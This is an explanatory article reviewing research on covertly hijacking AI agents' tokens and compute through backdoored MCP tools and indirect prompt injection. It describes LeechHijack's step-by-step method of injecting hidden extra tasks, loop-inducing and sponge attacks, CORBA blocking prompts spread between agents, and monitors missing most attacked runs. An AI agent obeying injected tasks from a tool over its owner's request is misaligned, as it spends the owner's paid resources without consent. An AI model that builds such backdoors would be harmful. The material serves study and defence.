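# Covert hijacking of AI agents' computing resources through backdoors and prompt injection

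## What computing resources does an AI agent have, and how can an outsider use them?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, decides on a step, calls a program to carry out that step, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop, stores the accumulated text and executes the steps. The programs the agent can call are its tools, and third parties write and host many of them.

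Every step an AI agent takes uses something its owner pays for, whether model usage, machine time or part of a monthly allowance. Covert compute hijacking means getting an agent to use some of this for an outsider's work (the extra task) while the owner's task still finishes normally. In *LeechHijack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built and tested one such attack, in which a tool with hidden code gives the agent extra questions to answer. This differs from LLMjacking, where an outsider uses someone else's model through stolen credentials or an exposed access point, because the hijacker never needs the owner's password.

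### The agent loop

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a convenient example because one of its engineers has published a detailed account of how it runs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as follows.

1. The harness puts together a prompt. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the machine, and the user's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model reads it as tokens, the units of text in which providers measure and bill model use (an English word is a little more than one token), and generates new tokens in reply.
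3. The reply is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder.
4. If the model has asked for a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the output to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies with a message and no further tool call.

A single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls before the final message arrives. The model's context is the text it can take into account at any one call. The context has a size limit, so it grows only until the token count passes a threshold, when Codex replaces the long conversation with a shorter version.

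Step 4 matters most for hijacking because it puts a tool's output, which may come from a program the owner has never inspected, in the same text as the owner's request. Codex labels each item by type, so the model can tell a tool's output from a user's message. But the label is only more information for the model, and no separate program checks that the model gives the item the right weight.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024. It has since donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. A tool's developer publishes an MCP server, which offers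 tools, data and prompts in a standard format to the agents that connect to it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the specification of 28 July 2026 as a break with the earlier standard. The new specification changed how requests travel between agents and servers, but a tool's developer still decides what text the tool returns.

Using an MCP server requires considerable trust. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox, which restricts what a command may read, write or contact, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Bolin also notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, so an owner who checked the tools at installation may be running different ones a week later.

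### Tokens, machine time and quotas

Model tokens are the most obvious resource. Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. In early October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens, and the stronger Claude Fable 5.1 at 10 and 50 dollars. The results of tool calls count as input. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and the PDF of a research paper about 125,000.

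Processor and graphics-card time on the host, the machine that runs the harness and its tools, is a separate resource. An agent with a shell can make the host compile code, search files or run any other program. In preliminary trials reported in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) had agents with terminal access launch a program that consumed as much of the machine's computing capacity as it could get. This method was crude and far from covert, but it shows that text fed to an agent can create load on a processor.

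If the owner runs the model on their own hardware, processing tokens takes up graphics-card time. No provider sends an invoice, but the owner pays for the electricity and waits longer for their own work. An owner who rents the host pays for running time separately from tokens. Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour for a running session of its hosted agents. Its code-execution containers, when billed separately from web tools, cost 5 cents an hour after the first 1,550 free hours each month. An organisation well inside that allowance would see no charge for container time that someone else had used.

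When an outsider uses part of an owner's quota or prepaid budget, the owner loses capacity rather than money. Providers limit how many requests a customer may send in a given period, and owners often set their own caps. An extra task that uses part of a quota has no visible effect until the owner's later work reaches the limit. Owners cannot easily set a cap that leaves nothing for an outsider, because a budget large enough for the most expensive legitimate runs leaves some unused in cheaper ones. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran coding agents four times on each of 500 programming problems, and the most expensive run at a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

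An outsider who can place text in the agent's context can use all three resources. The model uses tokens to read the text and respond, any command it runs uses the host machine, and both count against any quotas that apply.

### What a run costs

If a run consists of n calls to the model, its token cost is the sum over those calls:

C = (I₁ × p + O₁ × q) + (I₂ × p + O₂ × q) + … + (Iₙ × p + Oₙ × q)

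Here I is the number of input tokens at each call, O the number of output tokens, p the price of an input token and q the price of an output token. The harness sends the whole context at every call, so I₂ includes nearly all the tokens already counted in I₁, and I₃ includes nearly all those counted in I₂.

Suppose the first prompt is 10,000 tokens long. The model writes 1,000 tokens at each call, and each tool result adds 9,000, so the context grows by 10,000 tokens per step. The agent finishes at the fifth call.

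| Model call | Input tokens | Of these, sent before | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 150,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |

The final prompt contains 50,000 tokens, but the owner has paid for 150,000 input tokens in total. At the Sonnet 5.5 prices above, the run costs 30 cents for input and 5 cents for output. The total input for n calls is 10,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens, which grows with the square of n. Ignoring the limit on context length, a run of 50 calls, ten times as long, would use 12.75 million input tokens, or 85 times as many.

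Prompt caching reduces the cost of rereading. The provider saves its work on the earlier part of a prompt and charges less when the same text is sent again. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges a quarter more than the normal input price to store new text for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price to read it back. In the example, storing 50,000 new tokens costs 12.5 cents and rereading 100,000 old ones costs 2 cents. With output, the run costs 19.5 cents instead of 35. Rereading still adds up in long runs. Bai and colleagues found that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached rereading was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even though cached tokens have the lowest price. Overall, their coding agents used on the order of a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code.

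Suppose the first tool result also contains an unrelated question of 1,000 tokens, which the model answers at the second call in another 1,000. The question is part of the input at calls two to five, and the answer is part of the input at calls three to five. The owner therefore pays for 8,000 extra tokens, of which 7,000 are input and 1,000 are output. Without caching, this adds 2.4 cents, or about 7%, to the original bill. With caching, it adds 1.6 cents, or about 8%, mostly for writing the answer.

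This assumes that the agent can deliver the answer in a tool call it was going to make anyway. If it needs an extra model call, that call has to process the entire context again. Near the end of the run, the context is about 52,000 tokens, which cost about 10 cents at the full input price or about 1 cent from the cache. Without caching, the extra call can cost the owner several times as much as the question and answer did.

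### Prompt injection, backdoor and trigger

A prompt injection is text that an agent treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to instruct the agent. Lupinacci and colleagues explain that this works because a language model interprets instructions and data from the same input. An attacker can type the text into the conversation (direct injection) or place it in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a file or a tool result (indirect injection).

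A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a tool or a model and that stays dormant until a trigger activates it. The trigger can be, for example, a particular word in the input or a particular sequence of tool calls. In a tool, the backdoor is program code. In a model, an attacker can create one by tampering with the training data or with the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

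A harmless example, adapted from Zhang and colleagues, shows all three. A user asks an agent to tidy a table of dates. The agent calls a formatting tool, which returns the dates in a uniform format, as described. If the table contains the word "March", the tool also returns a geography question and a request for an answer. The agent works out the answer, passes it back the next time it calls the tool, and gives the user a correctly formatted table. The code that adds the question is the backdoor, the word "March" is the trigger, and the question, once it reaches the agent's context, is an indirect prompt injection.

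Nothing in this exchange breaks an access rule. The tool was allowed to return text, and the agent was allowed to think about it and call the tool again. The question itself is also unobjectionable, since a user could have asked it. The only problem is that it came from someone who isn't paying for the answer.

Terminology varies, and Lupinacci and colleagues treat backdoor attacks on agents and indirect prompt injection as the same thing. The formatting tool is an example of both, because its backdoor works by injecting text. But either attack can occur without the other. A web page can carry a planted instruction without any dormant code or trigger, and a model with a backdoor in its weights can react to a phrase that contains no instruction. The difference matters for defence because an owner can inspect a tool's code before installing it, if the developer publishes the code, but cannot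 inspect every page the agent will later read.

### Two precedents

The idea of using other people's computers to do calculations without breaking into them predates language models. In 2001, physicists and computer scientists at the University of Notre Dame demonstrated a method they called parasitic computing. Internet messages carry a checksum, a short sum over their contents, which the receiving computer recalculates to check that the message arrived intact. The researchers wrote candidate solutions to a logic problem into messages, set the checksums so that only a correct solution would match, and sent the messages to web servers in North America, Europe and Asia. Without their owners' knowledge, the servers checked the candidates, discarding wrong ones as damaged messages and replying to correct ones, typically with an error because they could not interpret the request.

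The researchers acknowledged that this was a hopeless way to get free computation. Sending and receiving a message took hundreds of machine cycles and yielded only a few additions. They noted that the method would be worthwhile only if the exported computation exceeded the work of exporting it. Agents easily meet this condition because a thirty-word question can trigger thousands of tokens of reasoning.

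From 2017, a script called Coinhive let websites make money by mining the cryptocurrency Monero on their visitors' processors while they read the page. Some site owners installed it openly as an alternative to advertising, and others didn't mention it. Intruders also added it to other people's sites. The page worked as usual, but the visitor's computer ran slower and used more electricity. The script could use only processor time, and only while the page stayed open. An AI agent may run unattended for hours, and it also has access to a commercial language model on its owner's account.

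## How does covert use differ from visible overload?

When an agent's compute is covertly hijacked, its owner still gets a correct answer, but with a somewhat larger bill. Other attacks on the same resources either run up a very large bill for a correct answer or prevent the agent from answering at all. This difference affects who has reason to complain and how soon.

### Two conditions for a covert hijacking

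Zhang and colleagues count a LeechHijack attack as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's extra task while its accuracy on the user's own task stays within an acceptable margin of its normal accuracy. If the agent answers the injected question but makes mistakes in the user's table of dates, the user has a reason to investigate.

The paper gives no figure for the margin. It reports accuracy for 49 combinations of model, agent framework, tool type and question set. In its tables, accuracy on the user's task fell by more than 5 percentage points in 17 combinations and by more than 10 points in 6, so a five-point margin would include 32 combinations and a ten-point margin 43. The largest fall, from 62.5% to 37.5%, was for the Pydantic-AI framework using browser tools on graduate-level science questions. Pydantic-AI accounts for five of the six largest falls. With OWL, another framework,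 accuracy never fell by more than six points.

Some of the change in accuracy is noise, since accuracy rose by almost 17 points under attack in two combinations and there is no obvious reason an unrelated quiz question would improve an agent's performance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack does not compromise the user's task, which seems fair for most of their settings but too generous for Pydantic-AI.

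The 77.25% success rate in the paper's abstract covers only the first condition. It is the average share of extra questions that agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered correctly, and the user's results appear separately. Neither condition limits cost, so an attack could in principle meet both and still double the bill. Zhang and colleagues address cost separately, as a matter of keeping token use within its normal variation.

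### Amplification and overload

An amplification attack makes an agent waste resources on a task it still completes. The wasted resources do no useful work for the attacker. Overload is resource use so high that tasks fail or the service stalls.

| | Covert hijacking | Amplification | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | The attacker, who gets work done for free | Nobody gets useful work, though the attacker may want to harm the owner | Nobody gets useful work, though the attacker may want the service to stop |
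| Does the user's task finish? | Yes, with roughly normal accuracy | Usually, but later | No, or only after a long delay |
| How much does the cost rise? | By about a fifth of a normal request per extra task in LeechHijack | From about one extra tool call to hundreds of times the normal output | Until a limit or a person stops it |
| Who notices first? | Possibly nobody, or someone who compares token use with the work done | Whoever pays the bill or runs the servers | Users whose tasks fail |

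A covert hijacker has a reason to keep the owner's costs low, because an owner who notices will remove the tool and end the free work. Someone running an amplification attack wants those costs to be high and only has to avoid monitoring that would cut the run short.

### Overthinking and unbounded drift

A survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, sorts attacks by their effect on the model's output, regardless of who benefits. Overthinking is excessive output that still serves the task and ends normally. A reasoning model that writes a long analysis of 2 + 3 before answering is overthinking, even if no attacker is involved. Unbounded drift is output that the task and the normal stopping process no longer reliably control, as when a model repeats itself in a loop or agents keep triggering each other.

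Overthinking and drift differ in whether the extra output still serves the original task and whether the model is still on course to stop. Length alone doesn't distinguish them, since a very long answer can stay on topic and end properly. When overthinking turns into drift partway through, the survey classifies the case by what mainly keeps the output going.

Covert hijacking fits neither description well. Answering the attacker's question is not overthinking, because the question does not serve the user's task. The model also answers and stops, without the loops that are typical of drift. The survey discusses LeechHijack in its section on agents but assigns it to neither class, although the two papers share several authors. The survey's taxonomy is more useful for amplification and overload, where the problem is too much output. In a covert hijacking, the amount of output may be ordinary,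 but some of it serves the attacker.

### Amplification that leaves the answer intact

In *Sponge Tool Attack*, Li and Wang (2026) tested a mild form of amplification that resembles overthinking. The attacker can only send the agent requests, not change its model or tools, so the victim is the platform that pays for the agent's work. A language model rewrites an ordinary request, keeping its meaning but leading the agent to call more tools before answering.

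To learn which rewrites work, Li and Wang used one model to write new versions of a request, judge the results, and turn the successful versions into general rules. They practised on 17 requests, with 15 rounds for each, and gave higher scores to versions that caused more tool calls and lower scores to versions that changed the meaning. After this, the attacker needs only one rewrite for each new request.

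Li and Wang then tested the rules on 1,775 requests from 13 datasets, using six models and a limit of either 15 or 40 tool calls per run. Runs grew by an average of 0.88 to 3.57 steps, depending on the model and the limit. They also compared accuracy for two models in four agent frameworks. Accuracy fell by at most 2.6 percentage points, and rose slightly in one of the eight pairings.

Their main results are measured in steps rather than tokens, so the cost is uncertain. The model rereads the context at each added call, and that context may be short or long. Some tools are also expensive to run themselves. Two extra steps might be a small part of a long run's bill or a large part of a short one's.

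Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, got far larger increases by changing the tool instead of the request. They altered only the text that the agent reads from ordinary MCP servers, leaving the function names and final results unchanged. When an agent calls an altered tool, the server returns a progress message requesting another call instead of the result. The model must write long filler text in each call. After a preset number of calls, the server returns the correct result and the agent finishes the user's task. An automated search tried many small edits to the server's text and kept those that worked best.

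Spreading output over several replies avoids a limit on earlier attacks, which mostly tried to make a model write one very long reply. Model services cap the tokens in a single reply, at 16,384 in these experiments, so an attack that uses n replies can produce up to n × 16,384 tokens. The researchers allowed a comparison attack six tool calls to match their own, which gives a ceiling of about 98,000 tokens. The attacked runs averaged between 57,000 and 90,000.

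The researchers ran 464 queries from two collections of tool-use problems, ToolBench and BFCL, on six models. The attack multiplied output tokens per query by 65.5 to 658. The highest factor was for Mistral Large on BFCL, where the average rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The factor was so high because Mistral Large normally needed so few tokens; its average under attack was the lowest among the twelve pairings of model and collection.

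The paper's abstract gives 658 as the factor by which cost per query increases, but that figure counts only output tokens. If a normal run makes two model calls with 2,000 input tokens each, it costs about 0.9 cents at the Sonnet 5.5 prices given earlier, nearly all of it for input. If the attacked run spreads its 57,255 tokens over six tool calls and rereads the earlier tokens each time without caching, it costs about a dollar. On these assumptions, the bill grows by a factor of roughly 110 rather than 658. That increase would still ruin the budget of anyone running thousands of queries a day.

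Most users would have received the right answer. Between 76% and 96% of attacked queries produced both the long chain of calls and a correct result, while 84% to 100% of normal queries produced a correct result. The gap was only 2 points for Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench but 19 for a DeepSeek version of Llama on BFCL. Wrong answers may not account for all of this gap, because an attacked query that didn't trigger the long chain counted as a failed attack even if the agent answered it correctly.

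All these runs took place in a simulator with fixed tool results, and each problem needed only one tool. The experiments therefore don't test whether an agent with several tools would give up on one that kept requiring more work.

### Runs that fail to stop

An agent in a loop has to decide when it has finished, and it usually does so with the same model that reads web pages and tool results. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied indirect prompt injections that make an agent judge its task still incomplete. It counts an attack as successful when the attack increases the number of steps the agent takes before stopping by more than a chosen factor.

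Xu and colleagues first wrote ten kinds of injection by hand. Some falsely report progress or appeal to authority, and others change what seems to count as finished or praise the agent for carrying on. The researchers tried each injection five times on each of 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of problems for general-purpose assistants, for a total of 3,000 runs for each of eight models. On average, the attacked runs took 2.33 times as many steps as normal ones.

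The effect varied by model and type of task. GPT-4o-mini took 3.50 times as many steps on average, while GLM-5 took only 1.31 times as many, and a few injections shortened Kimi-K2-Thinking's runs. Mathematical problems were less affected than open-ended research, presumably because an agent can check a sum more easily than it can check whether it has read enough sources.

LoopTrap automates the attack. It sends a model a few simple test questions to learn which kinds of injection work on it, then writes new injections to suit the model and the task. Xu and colleagues report that this multiplied the number of steps by 3.57 on average and by 25 at most. The average suggests that a typical run ended after a few times its normal length, although they describe the danger as unbounded computation.

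The LoopTrap experiments used simulated tools and measured steps instead of accuracy. This setup was reasonable for isolating the attack's effect on when agents stop, since real websites change and go offline. But the results don't show how often the user would still have received a correct answer, so it is unclear whether a given LoopTrap run is amplification or overload.

The CORBA attack is designed to overload systems in which several agents exchange messages. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as blocked if it gives the same useless response at every step from some point on. The injected prompt keeps the first agent blocked and makes it pass the prompt to its neighbours. In theory, the prompt eventually reaches every agent linked to the first by a chain of connections. The attack needs no harmful request, so a model's training to refuse such requests offers little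 protection.

Zhou and colleagues tested CORBA in AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for building groups of agents, with four models and five ways of connecting the agents. CORBA blocked between 57% and 98% of the agents and took about four to eight turns to peak. A simpler injection, which told agents to repeat an action many times and ask others to do the same, blocked between 32% and 82%. Agents connected in a star, with one agent at the centre, were generally blocked fastest. In a separate test with six agents talking freely, CORBA blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

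These figures measure lost availability, and the main results don't include token counts or costs. The four models, which include GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, are well behind current ones, so the percentages may not carry over. The mechanism is still clearly different from a covert hijacking, because once most of the agents repeat the same message, the user can see that no work is getting done.

### Where the categories overlap

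The user and whoever pays for the computing may see different signs of an attack. In the tool-server experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a user would mostly have seen a slow but correct response. Safety models that read the full record of each run flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs, because the extra work looked like part of the tool's procedure. But for one model, the attack raised energy use over the whole ToolBench test from 5.6 watt-hours to about 3,160, an increase that anyone comparing the totals would notice.

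The same attack also affected people who weren't using the altered tool. When the researchers ran an ordinary workload on the same machines, its speed fell by 35% to 66%. Long runs fill the graphics-card memory that holds the context of requests in progress, which leaves less room for other users' requests. An attack that amplifies resource use in one user's task, while still letting it finish, can therefore be an overload for other users if their requests time out.

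A spending limit can replace a large bill with a failed task, because a cap on tool calls that ends an endless run may also stop the agent before it finishes the user's task. Zhou and colleagues found that caps limited the damage from their altered tools but did not reliably prevent it, since the attack used up much of the remaining budget.

Small covert hijackings can also add up. In LeechHijack, each extra task used on average about 19% as much as a normal request. At that rate, adding k tasks to every request reduces the number of requests that fit within a fixed quota to 1/(1 + 0.19k) of the usual number. One extra task per request reduces capacity to 84%, and five reduce it to about half. An owner who normally uses 60% of a monthly quota would notice nothing with one extra task per request, but with five would run out before the end of the month, even though each request had finished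 normally.

Overload doesn't require an attacker either. When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 launched, heavy traffic and reasoning that took more compute than expected together exhausted the available capacity and disrupted the service, according to a survey by Zhang and colleagues. A stalled agent is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and an agent can be hijacked without ever stalling.

### How security catalogues classify these attacks

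The standard catalogues mostly classify attacks by the harm to the victim, which makes small covert hijackings hard to place. ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US non-profit MITRE, comes closest. Its *Resource Hijacking* entry covers attackers who use the resources of systems they have taken over for demanding tasks, such as mining cryptocurrency or sending spam. This matches the attacker's motive in a covert hijacking, but MITRE lists the type of impact as availability, meaning that the victim's system may slow down or stop. Under Compute Hijacking, the subdivision for processing power, MITRE notes that affected machines may become unresponsive.

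*MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious agent tools, follows the same scheme. It classifies resource hijacking as a violation of availability because it makes the agent less responsive and disrupts its tasks. For example, it describes a tool that starts heavy computations on the host's processor. A tool that injects a short question into the agent's context also takes resources, but it may not cause a delay that a user would notice.

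OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes Unbounded Consumption (LLM10) in its 2025 list for language-model applications. Zhou and colleagues cite this category when discussing resource exhaustion that amounts to denial of service. It fits their altered tools, as well as LoopTrap and CORBA, better than it fits LeechHijack, which depends on keeping consumption within its usual range.

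MITRE also keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, which has an entry called Cost Harvesting for attacks that run up the victim's costs. Amplification attacks aim to do this. For a covert hijacker, the victim's higher bill is an unwelcome side effect because it might reveal the attack.

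## How can a backdoored tool or model make an agent do someone else's work?

The developer of a tool is well placed to hijack an agent, because the agent reads whatever the tool returns and will often call the tool again. LeechHijack relies on little more than these two behaviors. Whoever controls a model's weights has even more power, because the model makes all the agent's decisions. But the published backdoors in model weights waste computing or steal data, and none appears to have made an agent do an outsider's computation.

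### How LeechHijack works

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish an MCP tool that contacts a server on the internet. The attacker cannot read the agent's memory, change the model or alter the sandbox, and the attack begins only after an owner installs the tool and the agent calls it. The agent must also keep earlier tool results in its context while it works, as nearly all agents do.

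The attack has five steps.

1. The agent calls the tool as part of the user's task. The tool does what its description promises and stores the result.
2. If the trigger condition holds, the tool fetches an extra task from the attacker's server and returns this instead of the stored result.
3. The agent takes the text for part of the job, adds the extra task to its plan and works out an answer. The task contains nothing harmful, so the model has no obvious reason to refuse.
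4. The agent calls the tool again to get on with the user's task, and its answer travels in the input of that call.
5. The tool passes the answer to the attacker's server and returns the result it stored in step 1. The agent carries on as if nothing had happened.

The date-formatting tool in the earlier example returned its question together with the dates. LeechHijack holds the dates back for one call, so the agent has a reason to call the tool again. The user still gets the right dates, but slightly later.

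Zhang and colleagues built three kinds of trigger, which respond to the content of the tool's input, the number of calls, or the context, such as a particular sequence of tools. When they reworded the inputs or added noise, the content trigger became unreliable. The other two held up better, partly because they had set the call-count trigger to fire at every call for this test.

The extra tasks come from a server, so a developer could publish a harmless tool, wait until many people had installed it, and then start sending tasks. Zhang and colleagues raise this as a possible escalation but did not test it. An owner who tested the tool before installing it would find nothing wrong, because the server would not yet be sending tasks.

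### Why the attack breaks no access rule

Like the date formatter, LeechHijack does only what the agent and the tool are already allowed to do. Zhang and colleagues call harm done entirely through permitted actions "implicit toxicity", and contrast it with attacks that break a rule or produce harmful output. They count prompt injection among those attacks, although LeechHijack's own extra task reaches the agent as an indirect prompt injection.

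They also describe the attack formally. If f(x) is the advertised result for input x and δ is the extra task, an honest tool returns R = f(x) and a hijacking tool returns R′ = f(x) + δ. The plus sign is informal because the two parts arrive in separate replies. An access control system checks whether the agent may call the tool and what the tool may reach, and both checks give the same result whether or not the tool adds an extra task.

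The formal argument about network access is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues write Cap(A) for what the agent may do and Cap(T) for what the tool may do. They state that a call implies Cap(T) ⊆ Cap(A), and conclude that a tool called by an agent with network access has network access too. But the formula means only that the tool can do no more than the agent, which is also true of a tool with no network access.

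The conclusion depends on how people deploy agents. On a local machine, the agent and its tools often run as a single process, and users grant network access to the whole process. If the tool runs on its developer's server, the developer needs no permission from the user, and the agent's next call delivers the answer there anyway. A harness that gave each local tool its own network permission could therefore block the local attack at step 2, but it would not affect a remote tool.

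### What the experiments covered

The user tasks came from GAIA, the set of general-assistant problems that LoopTrap also used, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The extra tasks were random questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Zhang and colleagues planted the backdoor in four types of tool: research and data, browser automation, file systems, and developer tools. These types make up 91.5% of the tools on the MCP platform they examined.

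The experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and compared three ways of deploying an agent. A localized agent and its tools run on the owner's machine, a hybrid agent uses tools that run on remote servers, and a cloud-hosted agent runs entirely on remote servers, as do its tools. The localized and cloud-hosted agents were built with the OpenManus framework, and the hybrid ones with Pydantic-AI and OWL. Each run could make at most 20 tool calls.

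Only DeepSeek ran in all four set-ups. The other three models ran only in localized OpenManus, so there are no results for combinations such as GPT-4o with remote tools.

### What an extra task costs

The table gives the average token counts that Zhang and colleagues report for the four models in localized OpenManus. The two percentage columns are calculated from those counts.

| Model and user tasks | Normal run | One extra task | Extra task as share of normal run | Change in whole run under attack |
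|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, GAIA | 113,906 | 8,888 | 7.8% | +8.5% |
| DeepSeek, GPQA | 59,825 | 6,229 | 10.4% | +2.3% |
| Qwen, GAIA | 50,280 | 5,149 | 10.2% | −9.8% |
| Qwen, GPQA | 31,458 | 9,118 | 29.0% | +50.8% |
| GPT-4o, GAIA | 45,420 | 5,919 | 13.0% | +24.0% |
| GPT-4o, GPQA | 29,650 | 7,308 | 24.6% | +40.6% |
| Gemini, GAIA | 78,106 | 5,994 | 7.7% | −7.9% |
| Gemini, GPQA | 31,381 | 7,161 | 22.8% | +22.2% |

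For DeepSeek on GAIA, an extra task used 8,888 tokens, or 7.8% of the 113,906 used in a normal run. For Qwen on GPQA, an extra task used 9,118 tokens, or 29% of the 31,458 used in a normal run. The extra tasks used nearly the same number of tokens, but Qwen's percentage is much higher because its normal runs used little more than a quarter as many tokens as DeepSeek's.

A multiple-choice question and a short answer might take only a few hundred tokens, so something else must account for most of the 5,000 to 9,000. Zhang and colleagues say one of the main reasons is the context that the model rereads. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which an added model call cost far more than the question itself. Their figures combine input and output tokens, which have different prices, so an extra task's share of the tokens may differ from its share of the bill.

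The last column shows how much the whole run changed, which varied much less regularly. DeepSeek's GAIA runs grew by roughly as much as one extra task would add. Qwen's GAIA runs became shorter even though the agent did extra work, while its GPQA runs grew by far more than one extra task would explain. The backdoor could fire several times in a run, which accounts for some of the larger increases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decreases to the agent taking a different path through the user's task after the interruption.

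The paper's main overhead figure, 18.62%, is therefore the typical size of an extra task, not a measured increase in the owner's bill. In the eight rows above, the actual change ranged from a 10% decrease to a 51% increase.

The reported averages are also strange. For Qwen on GPQA, an extra task used 4,823 tokens with research tools, 5,035 with browser tools and 9,000 with file tools. The reported average of 9,118 is higher than all three, so it can't be an ordinary average of them. It may cover tasks outside these tool types, or count several extra tasks in the same run. Calculating the share separately for each of the 49 combinations of model, framework, tool type and question set gives values from 3% to 37%, with a mean of about 13%. At that share, the extra work would cost the owner somewhat less than the headline figure suggests and be harder to notice.

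### How good were the answers?

An attacker wants correct answers, and hijacked agents gave fewer of them than the same models do under exam conditions.

| Model | Published MMLU accuracy | Accuracy on extra tasks during GAIA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.1% | 67.9% | −19.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.4% | 65.0% | −16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 75.6% | −13.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.4% | 43.6% | −39.8 |

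The average for the four models is 63%. The 77.25% in the paper's abstract is the mean of six results for DeepSeek alone: 67.91% and 75.23% in localized OpenManus, 86.84% and 77.14% in Pydantic-AI, and 79.56% and 76.83% in cloud-hosted OpenManus. OWL is missing from this comparison. An attacker who publishes a tool cannot choose which model its users run, so 63% is probably the better guide to what they would get from a mixed group of victims. It is still rough, because it weights four models equally and covers only one framework.

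The published scores come from the developers' own technical reports, where the test conditions may have been more favourable than an interruption in the middle of another job. Some of the gap might remain if a user asked the same question at the same point in the job. But the difference in conditions seems unlikely to explain Gemini's result, which was less than 20 points above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions.

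Accuracy also combines two kinds of failure. An agent may answer the extra question wrongly, or ignore it and go back to the user's task. The difference matters to an attacker, who can send an unanswered question to another victim but cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one by looking at it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest sending the same question to several victims and taking the most common answer. If three agents each had a 77.25% chance of being right and their errors were independent, at least two would be right about 87% of the time, which happens to match DeepSeek's published score. In practice the gain would be smaller, because agents running on the same model tend to fail on the same questions. Each answer would also use three agents' worth of tokens.

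### What happened to the user's task?

Most changes in accuracy on the user's task were modest, with Pydantic-AI as the main exception. The paper's text conflicts with its own table on how the models differed, and seems to have the directions reversed. According to the text, Gemini's accuracy fell most, by 8%, while Qwen's and GPT-4o's rose by 6% and 5.5%. In the table, Gemini improved in six of seven combinations, and an unweighted average over the seven gives a gain of nearly 8 points for Gemini and losses of 4.5 for Qwen and about 2 for GPT-4o.

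The groups of tasks were probably small as well. One of DeepSeek's results fell from 58.33% to 54.17%, which matches one more mistake in 24 tasks. Differences of a few points between models could easily be due to chance.

The results at the extremes suggest a trade-off between answering injected questions and completing the user's tasks. Gemini answered the fewest injected questions correctly and did better on the user's tasks. Pydantic-AI had the highest accuracy on injected questions, at 86.84% during GAIA, but lost about 10 points on average on the user's GAIA tasks. An agent that focuses fully on an injected question may be more likely to lose track of the user's task. Two cases can't establish this, and cloud-hosted OpenManus doesn't fit the pattern very well.

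A more serious gap is that the figures don't show how often the same run produced both a correct extra answer and a correct result for the user. If most of the correct extra answers came from runs where the user's task failed, the attack would be much less covert than the averages imply.

### How far the results carry over

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and several generations have since replaced them. Only new experiments can show whether newer models are more or less vulnerable. A stronger model should answer the extra question more accurately and recover more easily from the interruption, but it may also be better at recognising that formatting a date doesn't require answering a question about geography.

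The extra work was also limited to exam questions. Zhang and colleagues did not give hijacked agents anything as demanding as a GAIA problem, and they expect the attack to succeed less often on more complicated work. They argue that it would still be useful for simple jobs such as collecting information or writing text that follows a template, which is plausible, but they didn't test those jobs either.

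No independent group appears to have published a replication. The later attack *A2M* (2026) uses a similar malicious MCP tool. Its attacker also has no access to the model or its memory, and controls only the tool's name, description and output. To attack computing resources, *A2M* tries to trap the agent in redundant reasoning or repeated tool calls, which is amplification rather than covert hijacking. It also aims to steal data and alter files on the host. *A2M* adds to the evidence that a tool can steer an agent, but it doesn't test whether the agent would do something useful for the tool's developer.

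### Tools that use the processor directly

LeechHijack takes model tokens. A tool installed on the owner's machine can also take processor or graphics-card time. Once the agent has called the tool, the tool's code can run any computation the machine allows, without any further action by the model.

*MalTool* tested whether a coding model could produce malicious tools automatically. Its system asks the model for a tool with a particular malicious behaviour, runs the result in a controlled environment, and checks that it works and differs enough from earlier versions. If the tool fails either check, the model tries again with feedback. The researchers made 100 tools for each of 13 behaviours, including hijacking processors and hijacking graphics cards. They then inserted the malicious code into 5,727 real tools, about 440 for each behaviour.

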